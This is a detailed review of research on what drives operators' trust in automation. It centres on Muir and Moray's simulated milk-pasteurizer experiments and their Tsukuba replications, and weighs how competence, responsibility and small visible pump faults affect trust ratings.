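# Perceived competence as the basis of operators' trust in automation, and the weight of small visible faults

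## Supervising automation and the simulated milk plant

Automation is a machine or program that does a task a person would otherwise do. People usually supervise it. Pilots watch autopilots, technicians watch the controllers of power stations, and drivers watch cars that steer themselves, and all of them can switch the machine off and do the work by hand. Specialists in human factors, the field that studies how people and equipment work together, call these people operators. Since the 1980s they have studied why operators leave a machine in charge or take over from it, and trust is a good part of their answer.

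Much of the later work starts from two experiments by Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*. Participants ran a simulated milk pasteurization plant, parts of which sometimes malfunctioned. Muir and Moray concluded that operators' trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed, and that any sign of incompetence lowered it, even if the fault did not affect the plant's overall performance.

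### Supervisory control, trust and reliance

In a dairy control room, a worker might supervise an automatic controller that holds milk at the right temperature. The worker sets the target, watches the readings, changes the target when the readings drift, and occasionally switches the controller off and works the valves directly. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, call this supervisory control, which means starting, watching and adjusting a process that otherwise runs automatically. They distinguish it from ordinary manual control by the computer between the person and the process, which they compare to a knowledgeable member of staff. The dairy worker gives instructions to the controller and learns about the milk mostly through it.

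Bainbridge (1983) identified two kinds of task left to the operator of an automated process. The first is to monitor whether the automatic system is operating correctly. The second is to call a more experienced colleague or take over when it is not. An operator who takes over needs the manual skill to stabilize the process and must diagnose the fault before deciding whether to shut the process down or restore it.

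*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the definition of trust that nearly all recent studies follow: the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable to it. Researchers usually measure a worker's trust in the controller by asking for a rating. The worker relies on the controller by leaving the temperature to it or acting on its advice. An observer can measure this reliance without asking the worker, for instance as the share of time the controller is switched on. Monitoring is how often the worker checks on the controller. A worker can rely on the controller and still check it every few seconds.

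Reliance on automation is an imperfect measure of trust in it. An operator may distrust the controller but leave it running because a problem elsewhere in the plant needs attention first. Another may trust it but run the process by hand because they are confident in their own skill. John Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a dissertation that Moray supervised, found that operators' choices between manual and automatic control followed their trust in combination with their confidence in their own manual skill, and that individual leanings toward one or the other also mattered. The human-factors researcher Riley argued in 1994 that risk and mental workload may sway the choice more than trust does. A rating of trust is therefore fairly loose evidence of what an operator will do, and studies that measure both trust and reliance are more useful than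 studies that measure only one.

### Why Muir took up trust

In February 1983 nine specialists, including Moray, then at the University of Toronto, met for two days in Sarasota, Florida, at the workshop behind Sheridan and Hennessy's report. Computers were already taking over the moment-to-moment control of power plants, aircraft and command centres, but the group acknowledged that little was known about designing for the person who oversees them. Nobody could say how best to divide functions between people and computers, or how errors arise between the two. Government and industry were meanwhile adopting the technology simply because it was available. The group singled out trust as one of the concepts important to this new kind of system.

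Muir pursued that idea in a 1989 thesis at Toronto. It matters in practice because when operators can choose between manual and automatic control, the plant's performance depends partly on their choice. They may reject a good controller, taking on needless work and perhaps doing it worse, or keep using a bad one and let its errors through. If trust guides the choice, a designer who knows what trust depends on can predict the choice and perhaps improve it. Muir drew on psychologists' and sociologists' accounts of trust between people and set out to test how much of them applies to machines.

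That required a plant in which the experimenter could decide exactly what went wrong. The Sarasota group had compared the options for such research. Real plants are complicated and allow little experimental control. Large simulations are expensive and require long training. Small laboratory tasks are cheap but may leave out what matters most in a real control room. Muir's plant is toward the small end of that range. The group also concluded that experienced participants are essential. The milk-plant studies met that condition only partly, by training students until they could run the plant well.

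### The pasteurizer

In the doctoral thesis *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (University of Tsukuba, Japan, 2020), Jieun Lee rebuilt Muir and Moray's plant as a laptop program and described in detail how it worked.

Raw milk flows into a main vat. A pump sends it from there through a pipe to a heater, where steam warms it. After the heater the milk reaches a three-way valve, which sorts it by temperature:

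- Milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius counts as pasteurized and goes to the output vat.
- Milk above 85 degrees has burned and goes to a waste vat.
- Milk below 70 degrees is not yet pasteurized and returns to the main vat for another pass.

The operator controls the heater entirely by hand, setting both the flow and the temperature of the steam. Jieun Lee calculated the temperature of the heated milk with the standard equations for a parallel-flow heat exchanger, in which the hot and cold streams run side by side in the same direction and heat passes through the wall between them. The faster the milk moves through the exchanger, the less heat each litre picks up, so a change in pump speed tends to require a change in the steam. If the operator speeds up the pump without adjusting the heater, the milk may come back cold.

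The pump is the part of the plant that can run automatically, and all the experiments with this plant examine how people judge it. In manual mode, the operator types in a target flow rate. In automatic mode, the program matches the target to the rate at which raw milk enters the plant, to keep the level in the vat constant. The operator can switch modes at any time, and a label in the corner of the screen shows which is active.

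The score at the bottom of the screen is the amount of successfully pasteurized milk as a percentage of the amount that has flowed out of the main vat. Burned milk lowers the score, and so does milk that returns too cold, because it has to leave the vat again and is counted more than once in the total. Operators also had to keep the main vat at around 500 litres. In the test sessions, though not in training, the plant crashed and shut down if the vat ran empty.

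### Nine versions of one pump

Muir and Moray varied whether the pump delivered the flow the operator had asked for (its control) and whether the screen correctly reported the flow it delivered (its display). Each property could be free of error, have a constant error that was off by the same proportion every time, or have a variable error that changed unpredictably. Combining the three kinds of control with the three kinds of display gave nine pumps, and every participant worked with all nine.

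In the Tsukuba version a constant error was always 10% too high. A variable control error came from a bell-shaped distribution centred on the requested flow, with a standard deviation of 2% of the request. Jieun Lee used the same kind of random error for the display but gave no figure for its spread. Suppose an operator asks for 20 litres a second, the default rate in both replications. The nine pumps then behave like this:

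| | Honest display | Display 10% too high | Display with random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Exact control** | delivers 20, shows 20 | delivers 20, shows 22 | delivers 20, shows a figure near 20 |
| **Control 10% too high** | delivers 22, shows 22 | delivers 22, shows 24.2 | delivers 22, shows a figure near 22 |
| **Control with random error** | delivers about 20, shows the true flow | delivers about 20, shows 10% more than the true flow | delivers about 20, shows a figure near the true flow |

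An operator who works out that the pump always delivers 10% too much can ask for 18.2 litres and get 20, but cannot correct for a random error in this way. This is the reason for separating the two kinds of error, but the errors used at Tsukuba also differed in size. With a standard deviation of 2%, about 95 of every 100 deliveries fall within 0.8 litres of a 20-litre request, while the constant error misses by 2 litres every time. Any difference in results between the two pumps could therefore come from the pattern of the error or from its size.

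Jieun Lee's comparison of the designs lists six male engineering students as the participants in the original study. Muir's first experiment used graduate students with experience of process control or thermodynamics, who had much more relevant knowledge than a random undergraduate but well short of a professional plant operator's. They trained for at least seven sessions, and until they reached an average score of 80%. They then completed four runs with each of the nine pumps and rated their trust in the pump, along with several qualities that might underlie trust, such as competence and predictability. They also rated the three-way valve, so that Muir and Moray could see whether doubts about one component spread to another. The second experiment used engineering graduate students, but Lee records nothing further about its design.

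In the two experiments, Muir and Moray found that operators based their trust ratings mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust significantly, even one that had no effect on overall system performance. With a few exceptions, trust changed very little with experience. Distrust in one function of a component spread to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component or to other systems. Operators used the automation when they trusted it and switched to manual control when they distrusted it. The more they trusted the automation, the less they monitored it.

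### The replications at Tsukuba

The conclusions have lasted a long time, but they rest on only six people, and nobody repeated the experiment directly for more than two decades. A group including Jieun Lee and Makoto Itoh at Tsukuba and Yusuke Yamani at Old Dominion University in Virginia then did so twice. *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) reports the first replication. The second is an experiment in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* (Long, Lee and colleagues, 2022). Jieun Lee's thesis describes both. The group mainly studied which qualities of a machine predict trust at different stages of experience, but also examined the effects of the pump's errors.

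Twelve male students, six of them graduate students, took part in the first replication. Their average age was 22. They began with a manual, then practised controlling the pump by hand, switching modes and using the automatic mode, and finally ran the plant with a free choice between the two modes. They moved on to the test sessions once they had kept their score above 80% over four runs, which took 8 to 17 sessions, 9.7 on average. The experimenters told them that equipment problems in some plants might make manual or automatic control less effective, but not what the problems were. As in the original, each participant completed four runs with each pump. Each run lasted 80 simulation steps. After each run, the participant answered nine questions about the pump, translated into Japanese, by marking a 100-millimetre line from "none at all" or "not at all" to "extremely high".

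Three of the twelve participants let the vat run empty and crashed the plant, and the researchers dropped their data. That left nine people and 324 sets of ratings. Jieun Lee had calculated beforehand that ten participants would give a better than 80% chance of detecting a link reported in the original study, between overall trust early on and faith that the pump would cope with future situations. The final sample was one short, and the calculation, which covered only that link, doesn't show that nine people are enough to detect the effect of a small pump error on trust. Dropping the three participants is also a weakness because it removes the people whose sessions went worst.

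For the second replication, the group recruited six women and six men. All were engineering undergraduates, to match Muir's participants more closely. Two crashed the plant, leaving ten. This version was shorter in every respect. Participants trained until they averaged 80% or had completed seven sessions, which took 4.5 sessions on average. They then did a single run with each pump, in random order, giving 90 sets of ratings.

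| | Muir and Moray | Lee and colleagues | Long and colleagues, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 6 men, engineering | 12 men, 7 from engineering | 6 women and 6 men, engineering |
| Analysed after crashes | 6 listed | 9 | 10 |
| Runs with each pump | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Bonus for participants | yes | no | no |
| Average score | 97.3% | 93.6% | 87.5% |

Less practice would explain the falling scores, though the bonus may also have contributed. Participants in the first replication also left the pump in automatic mode far more of the time than Muir and Moray's participants did. An operator who never runs the pump by hand has fewer chances to notice that it delivers 22 litres when set to 20. Neither replication included questions about the three-way valve, because the original study had found no significant effects there, so neither can show whether distrust of the pump spreads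 to a separate component.

In the second replication, the researchers asked participants during the test sessions whether the pump they had been using had an error and, if so, what type. In the first, they had asked about differences between the pumps only in an interview at the end, which left it unclear whether participants had recognised the errors as they worked.

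## Perceived competence as the basis of trust

Muir and Moray compared several possible grounds for trust and concluded that it rests mainly on perceived competence. An operator might trust a pump because it does its job well, because it behaves the same way every time, or out of a general confidence that it will cope. Muir took the grounds from research on trust between people and turned each into a question about the pump. Her choice of grounds and her wording matter a good deal, because when the Tsukuba group put the same questions to new operators, a different ground ranked highest.

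### Muir's model

Muir published the model in 1987 and developed it in 1994, in the first part of *Trust in automation*. The model combines two accounts of trust between people, one from sociology and one from psychology.

The sociologist Bernard Barber (1983) described trust as a set of three expectations. The broadest is persistence, the expectation that the natural and moral order will hold, so that physical laws stay the same and people generally behave decently. Technical competence is the expectation that someone will perform their role well, as a patient expects of a surgeon. Fiduciary responsibility is the expectation that someone will put another person's interests before their own where duty requires it. A person can expect competence without expecting fiduciary responsibility, as when a patient trusts a surgeon's skill but suspects that the surgeon recommended the operation mainly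 for profit.

The psychologists John Rempel, John Holmes and Mark Zanna (1985) studied trust in close relationships and distinguished three grounds for it. Predictability comes from the partner's record of consistent behaviour. Dependability is a judgement about the partner's character, so the trust is in the partner rather than in particular actions. Faith is confidence about situations the couple has yet to face, and it goes beyond the evidence. Rempel and his colleagues expected a relationship to pass through the three in that order.

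Muir crossed the two accounts in a grid, which Jieun Lee reproduces. Barber's expectations form the rows and the three grounds form the columns, so each cell describes one expectation held on one ground. The persistence rows contain statements such as "nature is lawful", which hardly help an operator choose between one pump and another. The competence row is more useful. Applied to the pasteurizer, it comes out roughly like this:

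| Ground | Muir's general statement | An operator's version for the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | The machine's behaviour is predictable | Whenever I set it to 20 litres a second, it has delivered 20 |
| Dependability | The machine has a dependable nature | This is a sound pump |
| Faith | The machine will go on being dependable | It will cope if the inflow of raw milk changes in a way I haven't seen |

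The responsibility row has the same form: the machine has behaved responsibly, it is responsible by nature, and it will remain so. Muir also distinguished kinds of competence, using the engineer Jens Rasmussen's (1983) division of human performance into practised skills, learned rules and reasoning from knowledge. This distinction hardly applies to a pump that only has to deliver a flow rate.

She predicted that competence would explain trust in a machine better than responsibility would, and that trust would grow from predictability through dependability to faith, as it does between people. Workplace evidence gives some support for that order. Lee and See point to a similar progression in Zuboff's (1988) study, in which operators adapting to new technology began with trial and error, came to understand how the technology worked, and ended with faith in it.

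### Putting the model to the test

After each run, the operators rated the pump on these qualities:

| Quality | What the operator rated |
|---|---|
| Competence | how far the pump performs "its function properly" and delivers the flow requested |
| Responsibility | how far it performs "the task it was designed to do in the system" and keeps up the system volume |
| Predictability | how predictable its behaviour is from moment to moment |
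| Dependability | how far the operator can "count on the pump to do its job" |
| Faith | how well it will cope with other states of the system in future |
| Overall trust | "To what extent do you trust the pump?" |

The system volume is the amount of milk in the main vat.

Muir and Moray used regression to find out which of these qualities is most closely related to overall trust. Suppose a chart has one dot for each run, placed further right the more competent the operator rated the pump and higher up the more the operator trusted it. Simple linear regression finds the straight line that passes closest to the dots. R² is the share of the variation in trust that the line accounts for. It is 0 if the competence rating doesn't help predict the trust rating, and 1 if every dot lies on the line. The analyst then does the same with responsibility and compares the two values.

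They also used stepwise regression, in which the analyst starts with the best single predictor and adds another only if it clearly improves the prediction. This procedure can mislead when two ratings tend to rise and fall together. The analyst includes the slightly better predictor and may leave out the other, even though it would have predicted nearly as well by itself.

According to Jieun Lee, competence predicted trust better than responsibility did for eight of the nine pumps in the original study. Responsibility was the better predictor for the pump that delivered 10% too much and had a random error in its display. Muir and Moray concluded that competence mattered most, but that responsibility also contributed to trust independently.

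To trace how trust develops, they compared three moments: the first training session, the last training session, and a late run with the faultless pump. Faith predicted trust best at the start, then dependability, and finally predictability. Muir had expected the reverse order, though the result is easy to explain afterwards, since someone who has just met a machine has no record to go on and can only guess how it will behave. But an analysis of one moment has only one data point per operator, or six if it covers the six men Jieun Lee lists. With six points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant, and one person's change of mind can change which quality predicts trust best.

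### What the replications found

Neither result held up at Tsukuba.

| | Muir and Moray | First replication | Second replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better predictor of trust | competence, with 8 of 9 pumps | responsibility, with 8 of 9 | responsibility, with 7 of 9 |
| Best ground, first training session | faith | dependability | dependability |
| Best ground, last training session | dependability | dependability | faith |
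| Best ground, faultless pump in the test sessions | predictability | dependability | dependability |
| Time in automatic mode | 11.7% | 63.9% | 26.9% |

Across all 324 sets of ratings in the first replication, responsibility accounted for 76% of the variation in trust and competence for 62%. In both replications, competence predicted trust better than responsibility did for the pump that delivered 10% too much and had a random display error, whereas in the original study it had done worse for that pump. The difference was very small in the first replication, at 0.58 and 0.56. Jieun Lee mentions differences in culture and period as possible reasons for the reversal but acknowledges that there is too little evidence to be sure.

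For the second replication, Lee gives R² values of 0.67 for responsibility and 0.21 for competence, which would be a much wider gap. These figures are suspect because the competence column of the same table includes a value of −0.54 for one of the pumps, and a share of variation can't be negative. Some programs calculate an adjusted R² that can fall below zero, but with ten ratings and one predictor it can't go below −0.125. The columns may instead hold the weights of the two ratings in a joint equation, and such weights can be negative. Weights of 0.67 and 0.21 would still favour responsibility, but they wouldn't mean that it explained three times as much of the variation in trust.

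Dependability was a very strong predictor in the first replication, with R² values between 0.86 and 0.92 at the three moments in the table and at a fourth, just after operators first used the automatic mode, while faith never rose above 0.69. In the second replication, dependability was the best predictor at three of the four moments. Faith did better at the end of training, but its Bayes factor, which compares how well a model fits the data with and without a given predictor, was only slightly higher than predictability's (50 versus 45).

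Operators in the second replication also noted when they felt they had understood each part of the plant. Dependability predicted trust best when they reached that point with the pump, and faith predicted it best when they reached it with the heater. Jieun Lee suggests that a feeling of understanding the whole plant may lead to faith. There were about ten operators, so chance is at least as good an explanation.

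Lee attributes dependability's general success mainly to history, since people now meet automation everywhere and may approach a new machine differently than students did in the 1980s. A simpler explanation, suggested by the wording of the questions, is that an operator who can count on the pump to do its job more or less trusts it already. The questions on faith and predictability cover narrower things, such as how the pump will behave in the next moment, so dependability should be the quality most closely related to trust. That doesn't explain why it was at only one of three moments in the original study, which used the same questions in English. The tiny samples could account for the difference, and so could the translation into Japanese, if it made some of the questions more alike in meaning.

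FORRT, a group that promotes reproducible research, lists the 2021 replication as failed in its online atlas of replications. That verdict is fair for the order of the three grounds but too simple for competence, because it leaves open whether operators' trust really had a different basis or the two rival questions were too similar to tell apart.

### Whether competence is another word for trust

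The worry about dependability also applies to competence. A pump has only one thing to do, so an operator who thinks it does that properly has little reason to distrust it. If operators take the questions about competence and trust to mean nearly the same thing, the high correlation between their answers reflects the meaning of the words and is weak evidence of where trust comes from.

In theory, perceived competence and trust are distinct. Lee and See borrow a sequence from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour when circumstances allow. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) likewise separates judgements of trustworthiness, attitudes of trust and trusting behaviour. On either account, a competence rating measures what the operator believes about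 the pump, and the overall trust rating measures the operator's attitude to it. These can differ when the stakes are high. For example, a driver may believe that a car steers itself very well and still not trust it on a mountain road. Students running a simulated dairy would seldom have felt such a conflict, so belief and attitude were probably more closely correlated in these experiments than they would be in a real control room.

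The form of the questionnaire may have raised the correlation further. Razin and Feigh (2023), in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, reviewed 62 questionnaires on trust in machines, including Muir's, and found that about 8% of the experiments they sampled used hers. They warn that similarly worded questions tend to get similar answers, and that people who are inclined to agree will agree with everything unless some of the questions are negative. All of Muir's questions begin with the same words, and a high mark is always favourable to the pump. Pooling the ratings makes the problem worse, because nine people supplied all 324 sets, 36 each. Someone who habitually marks near the right-hand end of the line adds 36 dots to the top right corner of the chart, and someone who gives lower marks adds 36 lower down. Together the dots form a rising line even if neither person's trust follows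 their opinion of the pump from one run to the next.

Even if the ratings of trust and competence measure different things, their correlation doesn't show which one depends on the other. Operators who already trust a pump may rate its competence higher, or both ratings may depend on something else, such as the score on the screen. Participants in the first replication told the experimenters that they cared a great deal about the score. Its correlation with trust was 0.18 in that replication and 0.36 in the second, so it may have had some influence, but not enough to explain correlations as high as those between trust and competence.

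The experiment's design gives better evidence of cause. The experimenters chose the pumps' faults themselves, so if operators trust a faulty pump less than a sound one, the fault lowered their trust. A pump with a constant error, such as always delivering 10% too much, is perfectly predictable but doesn't deliver what the operator asked for. Muir and Moray's operators trusted such a pump less than an exact one, which predictability can't easily explain. However, they may also have come to think it less dependable as well as less competent, or worse for the plant as a whole. To isolate competence, an experimenter would have to change operators' opinion of it without changing their other opinions of the pump, which seems very hard to do when these qualities overlap so much.

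### Good purpose in a machine without motives

A person, such as a surgeon, can be competent without having good intentions, but a pump has no interests to put ahead of the operator's. In her model, Muir defined responsibility as the expectation that motives are reliable. In her questionnaire, she asked about function instead, meaning whether the pump does its designed task and keeps up the volume in the vat. A pump that lets the vat run low is rated poorly on this question because of its performance. The comparison of competence with responsibility therefore did not test whether trust in a machine depends on good intentions.

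Lee and See deal with the problem by assigning the intentions to the designer. They distinguish three bases of trust:

- Performance is what the automation does, including how reliably and how ably it does it.
- Process is how it works, and in particular whether its algorithms suit the situation.
- Purpose is why someone developed it, and whether people are using it as the designer intended.

For the pump's automatic mode, performance is the flow it has delivered so far, process is the rule that matches the flow to the incoming milk, and purpose is the designer's aim of keeping the vat level steady. Operators can reason from one basis to another. They can use the rule to estimate what the pump will do when the inflow doubles, or they may work out the rule after watching the pump for long enough. Lee and See expect trust to suffer when such inferences conflict with what the operator sees.

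Lee and See sort the concepts from both of Muir's sources into performance, process and purpose. Barber's competence becomes performance, persistence becomes process and fiduciary responsibility becomes purpose. Predictability, dependability and faith, from the other source, become performance, process and purpose in turn. A single list of three is easier to use than Muir's grid, but it has no place for an operator's faith in a machine's competence. Muir's grid allows that combination, whereas Lee and See put faith under purpose and competence under performance. The boundaries between their categories are also unclear. They include predictability in their definition of performance, but put it under process when they classify one of the earlier studies.

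Thomas Sheridan, one of the first engineers to write about trust in automation, had the same difficulty with Muir and Moray's terms. Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, compares them with his own list and calls competence "almost a synonym for robustness", by which he means the ability to perform variations of a task. He also argues that trust in automation will come to resemble trust in a person as machines become more intelligent, and proposes judging machines by moral attributes such as care, fairness and loyalty, taken from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. The proposal is conceptual, and he presents no data for it. As he defines them for machines, several of these attributes are partly about performance. Fairness includes behaving consistently, and respect for authority includes performing as requested, which is close to Muir's question about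 competence.

Razin and Feigh are more wary of moral language and advise against calling a machine benevolent, since the word may imply that it is kind or capable of goodwill. They prefer to ask whether users expect the machine to support their goals. Among 25 questionnaires that divide trust into several factors and met Razin and Feigh's standards of reliability and validity, 19 had a factor for capability, 15 had one for this expectation of support, and 9 had one for keeping to norms and agreements. Capability is thus the part of trust that researchers most often manage to measure separately. The count is weak evidence of how much capability matters to users, because a questionnaire can only measure what its writers included.

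Asking about purpose makes more sense with current AI systems than with a milk pump, because users know that a company built the system and may have views about its motives. *Feasibility of a multimodal AI-based clinical assessment platform in emergency care* (2025), a small pilot study, used a questionnaire that follows the same three bases. On a five-point scale, participants gave the system's performance an average of 3.62, its understandability and predictability 4.12, and its developers' intentions 4.40. They evidently thought better of the system's purpose than of its competence. General trust averaged 3.92, between the ratings for performance and intentions, but averages alone can't show which of the two affected it more.

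Competence may also matter more in some settings than in others. Sheridan contrasts the mechanism that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency, where reliability is nearly all that counts, with a coffee machine that its owner returns because the instructions make no sense. Professional operators may also care more about understanding than students do. In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe and colleagues (2018) studied a working rail automation system. They caution that laboratory participants know little about the domain, have little at stake, and may not have time to develop some aspects of trust. Jieun Lee cites their finding that predictability was important to rail operators as a possible sign that simulations miss something. Operators who cannot safely ignore a small error have more reason to care whether they can predict the next one.

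### The pump or the plant

If Muir's responsibility question is really about performance, then performance is still the basis of trust after the replications. They then raise the narrower question of whether operators judge the pump by how well it does what they set it to do or by how well it serves the plant.

The two ratings are difficult to separate. Their correlation was 0.79 across the first replication, and between 0.64 and 0.97 for individual pumps. Razin and Feigh say the average correlation between questions that measure the same thing is normally 0.15 to 0.50, and treat higher values as a sign of redundancy. Muir's two questions exceed that range although they are supposed to measure different things. For two of the pumps, the ratings overlapped so much that Jieun Lee's own checks flagged the regression as unreliable.

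Still, the reversal wasn't simply due to chance. The pooled correlations give an R² of about 0.79 for predicting trust from both ratings together. Adding competence to responsibility therefore raises R² by only 0.03, from 0.76, while adding responsibility to competence raises it by 0.17, from 0.62. In this group of nine people, the responsibility ratings contained information about trust that the competence ratings lacked.

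The operators' use of automatic mode may explain part of this. The competence question mentions requested flow rates, but an operator in automatic mode doesn't request any. The program sets the target to keep the vat level steady, and the responsibility question is about the vat level. Muir and Moray's operators worked mostly by hand, so they could usually compare the flow they had typed in with the flow on the display. Operators in the first replication had far fewer chances to make that comparison.

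Three people in the first replication ran the pump only by hand, and three used only the automatic mode. Competence predicted trust better in the manual group and responsibility did so in the automatic group, as this explanation would suggest. But each group had only three people, and the two ratings had a correlation of 0.89 in the manual group, which leaves little room for one to predict trust better than the other. The second replication also fits the explanation less well, because responsibility was still the better predictor even though participants used the automatic mode only 26.9% of the time.

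The operators' aims may have mattered more than the mode they used. Jieun Lee asked eleven of them, after their first run in automatic mode, what counted most toward their trust in the pump. Seven named a high score, and for all seven, trust had a higher correlation with responsibility than with competence. The other four named understanding how the system worked, and they split evenly between responsibility and competence. Under Lee and See's definition, trust concerns whether an agent will help a person achieve their goals, so people who want different things from the same pump could reasonably trust it for different reasons.

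An operator's reaction to a small fault should also depend on whether they judge the pump by its own flow or by what it does for the plant. If they judge it by whether it delivers the requested flow, they have a reason to trust it less when it delivers 22 litres instead of 20. They have much less reason to if they judge it by its effect on the plant, which may still produce just as much pasteurized milk.

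## Visible faults that leave the output unharmed

A sign of incompetence is anything the operator notices that suggests the automation isn't performing its function properly. Muir and Moray's pump is meant to deliver the flow the operator requests, so the usual sign is a displayed figure that differs from the one the operator typed in. An operator can miss a real fault, such as a pump delivering the wrong flow, and can also see signs of incompetence in automation that is working as its designers intended. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* (2003), a literature review for EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic management (ATM) in Europe, describes a familiar example of the second case, the nuisance alert. A tool correctly warns a controller about a conflict between aircraft that the controller has already dealt with, so the warning is only a distraction.

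### One request, three faulty pumps

How much trust a fault costs may depend on whether the operator can see it, how large it is, whether the operator can predict it, and whether it harms the result. These properties are easy to confuse because they tend to occur together. A large fault, for instance, is usually both easy to see and harmful. With a simulated pump, an experimenter can separate them. Suppose the operator asks for 20 litres a second and gets one of these:

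| | Delivers 22, shows 22 | Delivers 20, shows 22 | Varies around 20, shows the true flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Can the operator see it?** | Yes, by comparing the screen with the request | Yes, in the same way | Perhaps, as a flicker between figures such as 19.7 and 20.4 |
| **How large is it?** | 2 litres | 2 litres, but only on the screen | About 0.3 litres on average |
| **Can the operator predict it?** | Yes | Yes | No, although the average is right |
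| **Does it harm the result?** | It can, because the milk moves too fast for the heater setting and the vat drains | Not unless the operator reacts to it | Very little, because the highs and lows mostly cancel out |

The size in the last column assumes the random control error used at Tsukuba.

The pumps in the first two columns look identical on the flow display, so the operator has to check something else, such as the level in the main vat, to tell them apart. When raw milk comes in at 20 litres a second and none returns from the heater, the vat loses 2 litres a second if the pump is really delivering 22, but its level stays the same if only the display is wrong.

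A harmless display fault can become harmful if the operator corrects for it as though the pump were at fault. When a pump delivers 10% too much, asking for 18.2 litres is the right correction, because it yields about 20. If only the display is wrong, the screen will still show 20 and the correction will seem to have worked, but the pump will now deliver 18.2 litres and the vat will slowly fill.

### The original finding

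Muir and Moray found in *Trust in automation. Part II* that even harmless faults lowered trust. These faults were most likely display errors, since those don't change the flow of milk.

According to Jieun Lee's comparison of the studies, Muir and Moray's operators trusted a pump with exact control most, one with a constant control error less, and one with a variable control error least. The order was the same for the display, with trust highest when it was accurate, lower when it had a constant error, and lowest when the error was variable. Operators apparently trusted the pump less when its display showed the wrong flow, much as they did when it delivered the wrong flow. If their trust had depended only on the plant's output, the display should have made little difference.

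In another experiment, John Lee and Moray (1992) had people rate their trust in a pasteurization plant on three scales, for its performance, the process behind it and its purpose. Lee and See report that the plant's level of performance explained more of the variation in the performance rating than in the other two, while whether there was a fault affected the process rating most. A fault may therefore make operators doubt how a machine works even when they are satisfied with what it produces.

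Muir also found that larger faults reduced trust more. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* describes the decline as looking roughly exponential, which could mean either that trust falls steeply at first and then levels off, or that it falls slowly at first and then faster, so that small errors reduce it only a little. Only the first curve would support the idea that small faults carry unusual weight. On that curve, if an error of 10% lowered trust from 80 to 60, doubling the error might lower it only to 45.

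Moffa and Stokes (1997), whose work the same review summarises, studied medical staff using a computer system that supported diagnosis and found that only large discrepancies made the staff doubt it. They suggested that the staff trusted the system highly and deferred to it as an expert. The staff may also have had less to compare its output with than a pump operator who knows that the figure should be 20. A doctor who consults a diagnostic system usually doesn't have the right answer yet, so a slightly wrong suggestion may not look wrong. Moffa and Stokes warned that such small errors could gradually lower the quality of diagnostic support if nobody corrected them.

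Trust can fall without harm, but harm can still affect it. In a small air traffic simulation by Masalonis and colleagues (1998), controllers trusted an automated aid less when it failed to warn them of an impending conflict than when it gave a false alarm. The researchers attributed this to the more serious consequences of a missed conflict. But a missed warning and a false alarm differ in other ways, including how the controller discovers them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of harm.

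### The same faults at Tsukuba

In both replications, only the display had a statistically significant effect on overall trust, and only the control had one on the score. Averaging Jieun Lee's results for the individual pumps gives the following figures, with trust out of 100:

| | Trust, first replication | Score, first replication | Trust, second replication | Score, second replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
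| **Exact control** | 80.3 | 95.1 | 81.4 | 89.6 |
| **Constant control error** | 76.3 | 90.8 | 75.7 | 83.6 |
| **Variable control error** | 80.3 | 94.9 | 81.3 | 89.2 |
| **Honest display** | 83.0 | 93.5 | 83.6 | 89.1 |
| **Constant display error** | 79.0 | 94.4 | 80.0 | 87.2 |
| **Variable display error** | 74.9 | 92.8 | 74.7 | 86.1 |

Two averages in the text of the thesis conflict with its tables. For the first replication, the text gives a score of 95.08 with variable control errors, but that is the average for exact control. The average for variable errors is 94.89, which hardly changes the comparison with the 90.78 for constant errors. For the second replication, the text gives average trust of 88.33 with an honest display, which can't be right because no individual pump averaged more than 86.93.

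Both replications reproduced Muir and Moray's order for display errors. Trust was about 8 points lower with a variable error than with an accurate display in the first replication, and about 9 points lower in the second. The order for control errors was different. Operators trusted pumps with a variable control error as much as exact ones, and trusted those with a constant error least.

Constant control errors lowered the score the most, as their size would suggest, by about 4 points in the first replication and 6 in the second. Trust in the pumps with these errors was also 4 and 6 points lower, but neither difference was significant. Lee concludes that trust depends on how a system displays information, and that performance depends on how it controls the process.

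Two of the nine pumps can be compared more closely because both display 22 litres, though one delivers 20 and the other 22. Average trust in the pump that only misreported the flow was 82.5 in the first replication and 79.4 in the second, compared with 80.2 and 78.5 for the one that delivered too much. The scores differed more, at 95.9 and 88.3 in the first replication and 88.2 and 85.6 in the second. One would expect this pattern if operators judged the pumps mainly by the figure on the screen, but with so few people, the similarity in trust could also be a coincidence.

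### What nine or ten people cannot show

The replications give some support to Muir and Moray's claim that trust can fall without any loss of output. They give much weaker support to the reverse, that output can fall while trust stays the same, because that conclusion depends on treating a non-significant difference as no difference.

The estimates from the first replication are very uncertain. Trust differed by 8.1 points between an accurate display and one with a variable error, with a t statistic of 2.40 for nine people. That implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 15.8 points, so the true difference could be almost zero or about twice the observed one. If the comparison between exact control and a constant control error was about equally noisy, its interval runs from a rise in trust of about 4 points to a fall of about 12. A fall of 12 points would be larger than the statistically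 significant display effect.

With nine people, a comparison of this kind has an 80% chance of detecting a fall only if the average fall is slightly larger than the standard deviation of the individual falls. Given the spread seen for the display, the average fall would have to be about 11 points. The experiment could easily have missed a fall of 5 or 6 points.

Only the display effect was significant, but that doesn't show that display errors reduce trust more than control errors do. To show that, Lee would have had to compare the two effects directly. Trust fell by an estimated 8 points with a variable display error and 4 with a constant control error in the first replication, and by 9 and 6 in the second. Those differences are small compared with the uncertainty in each estimate.

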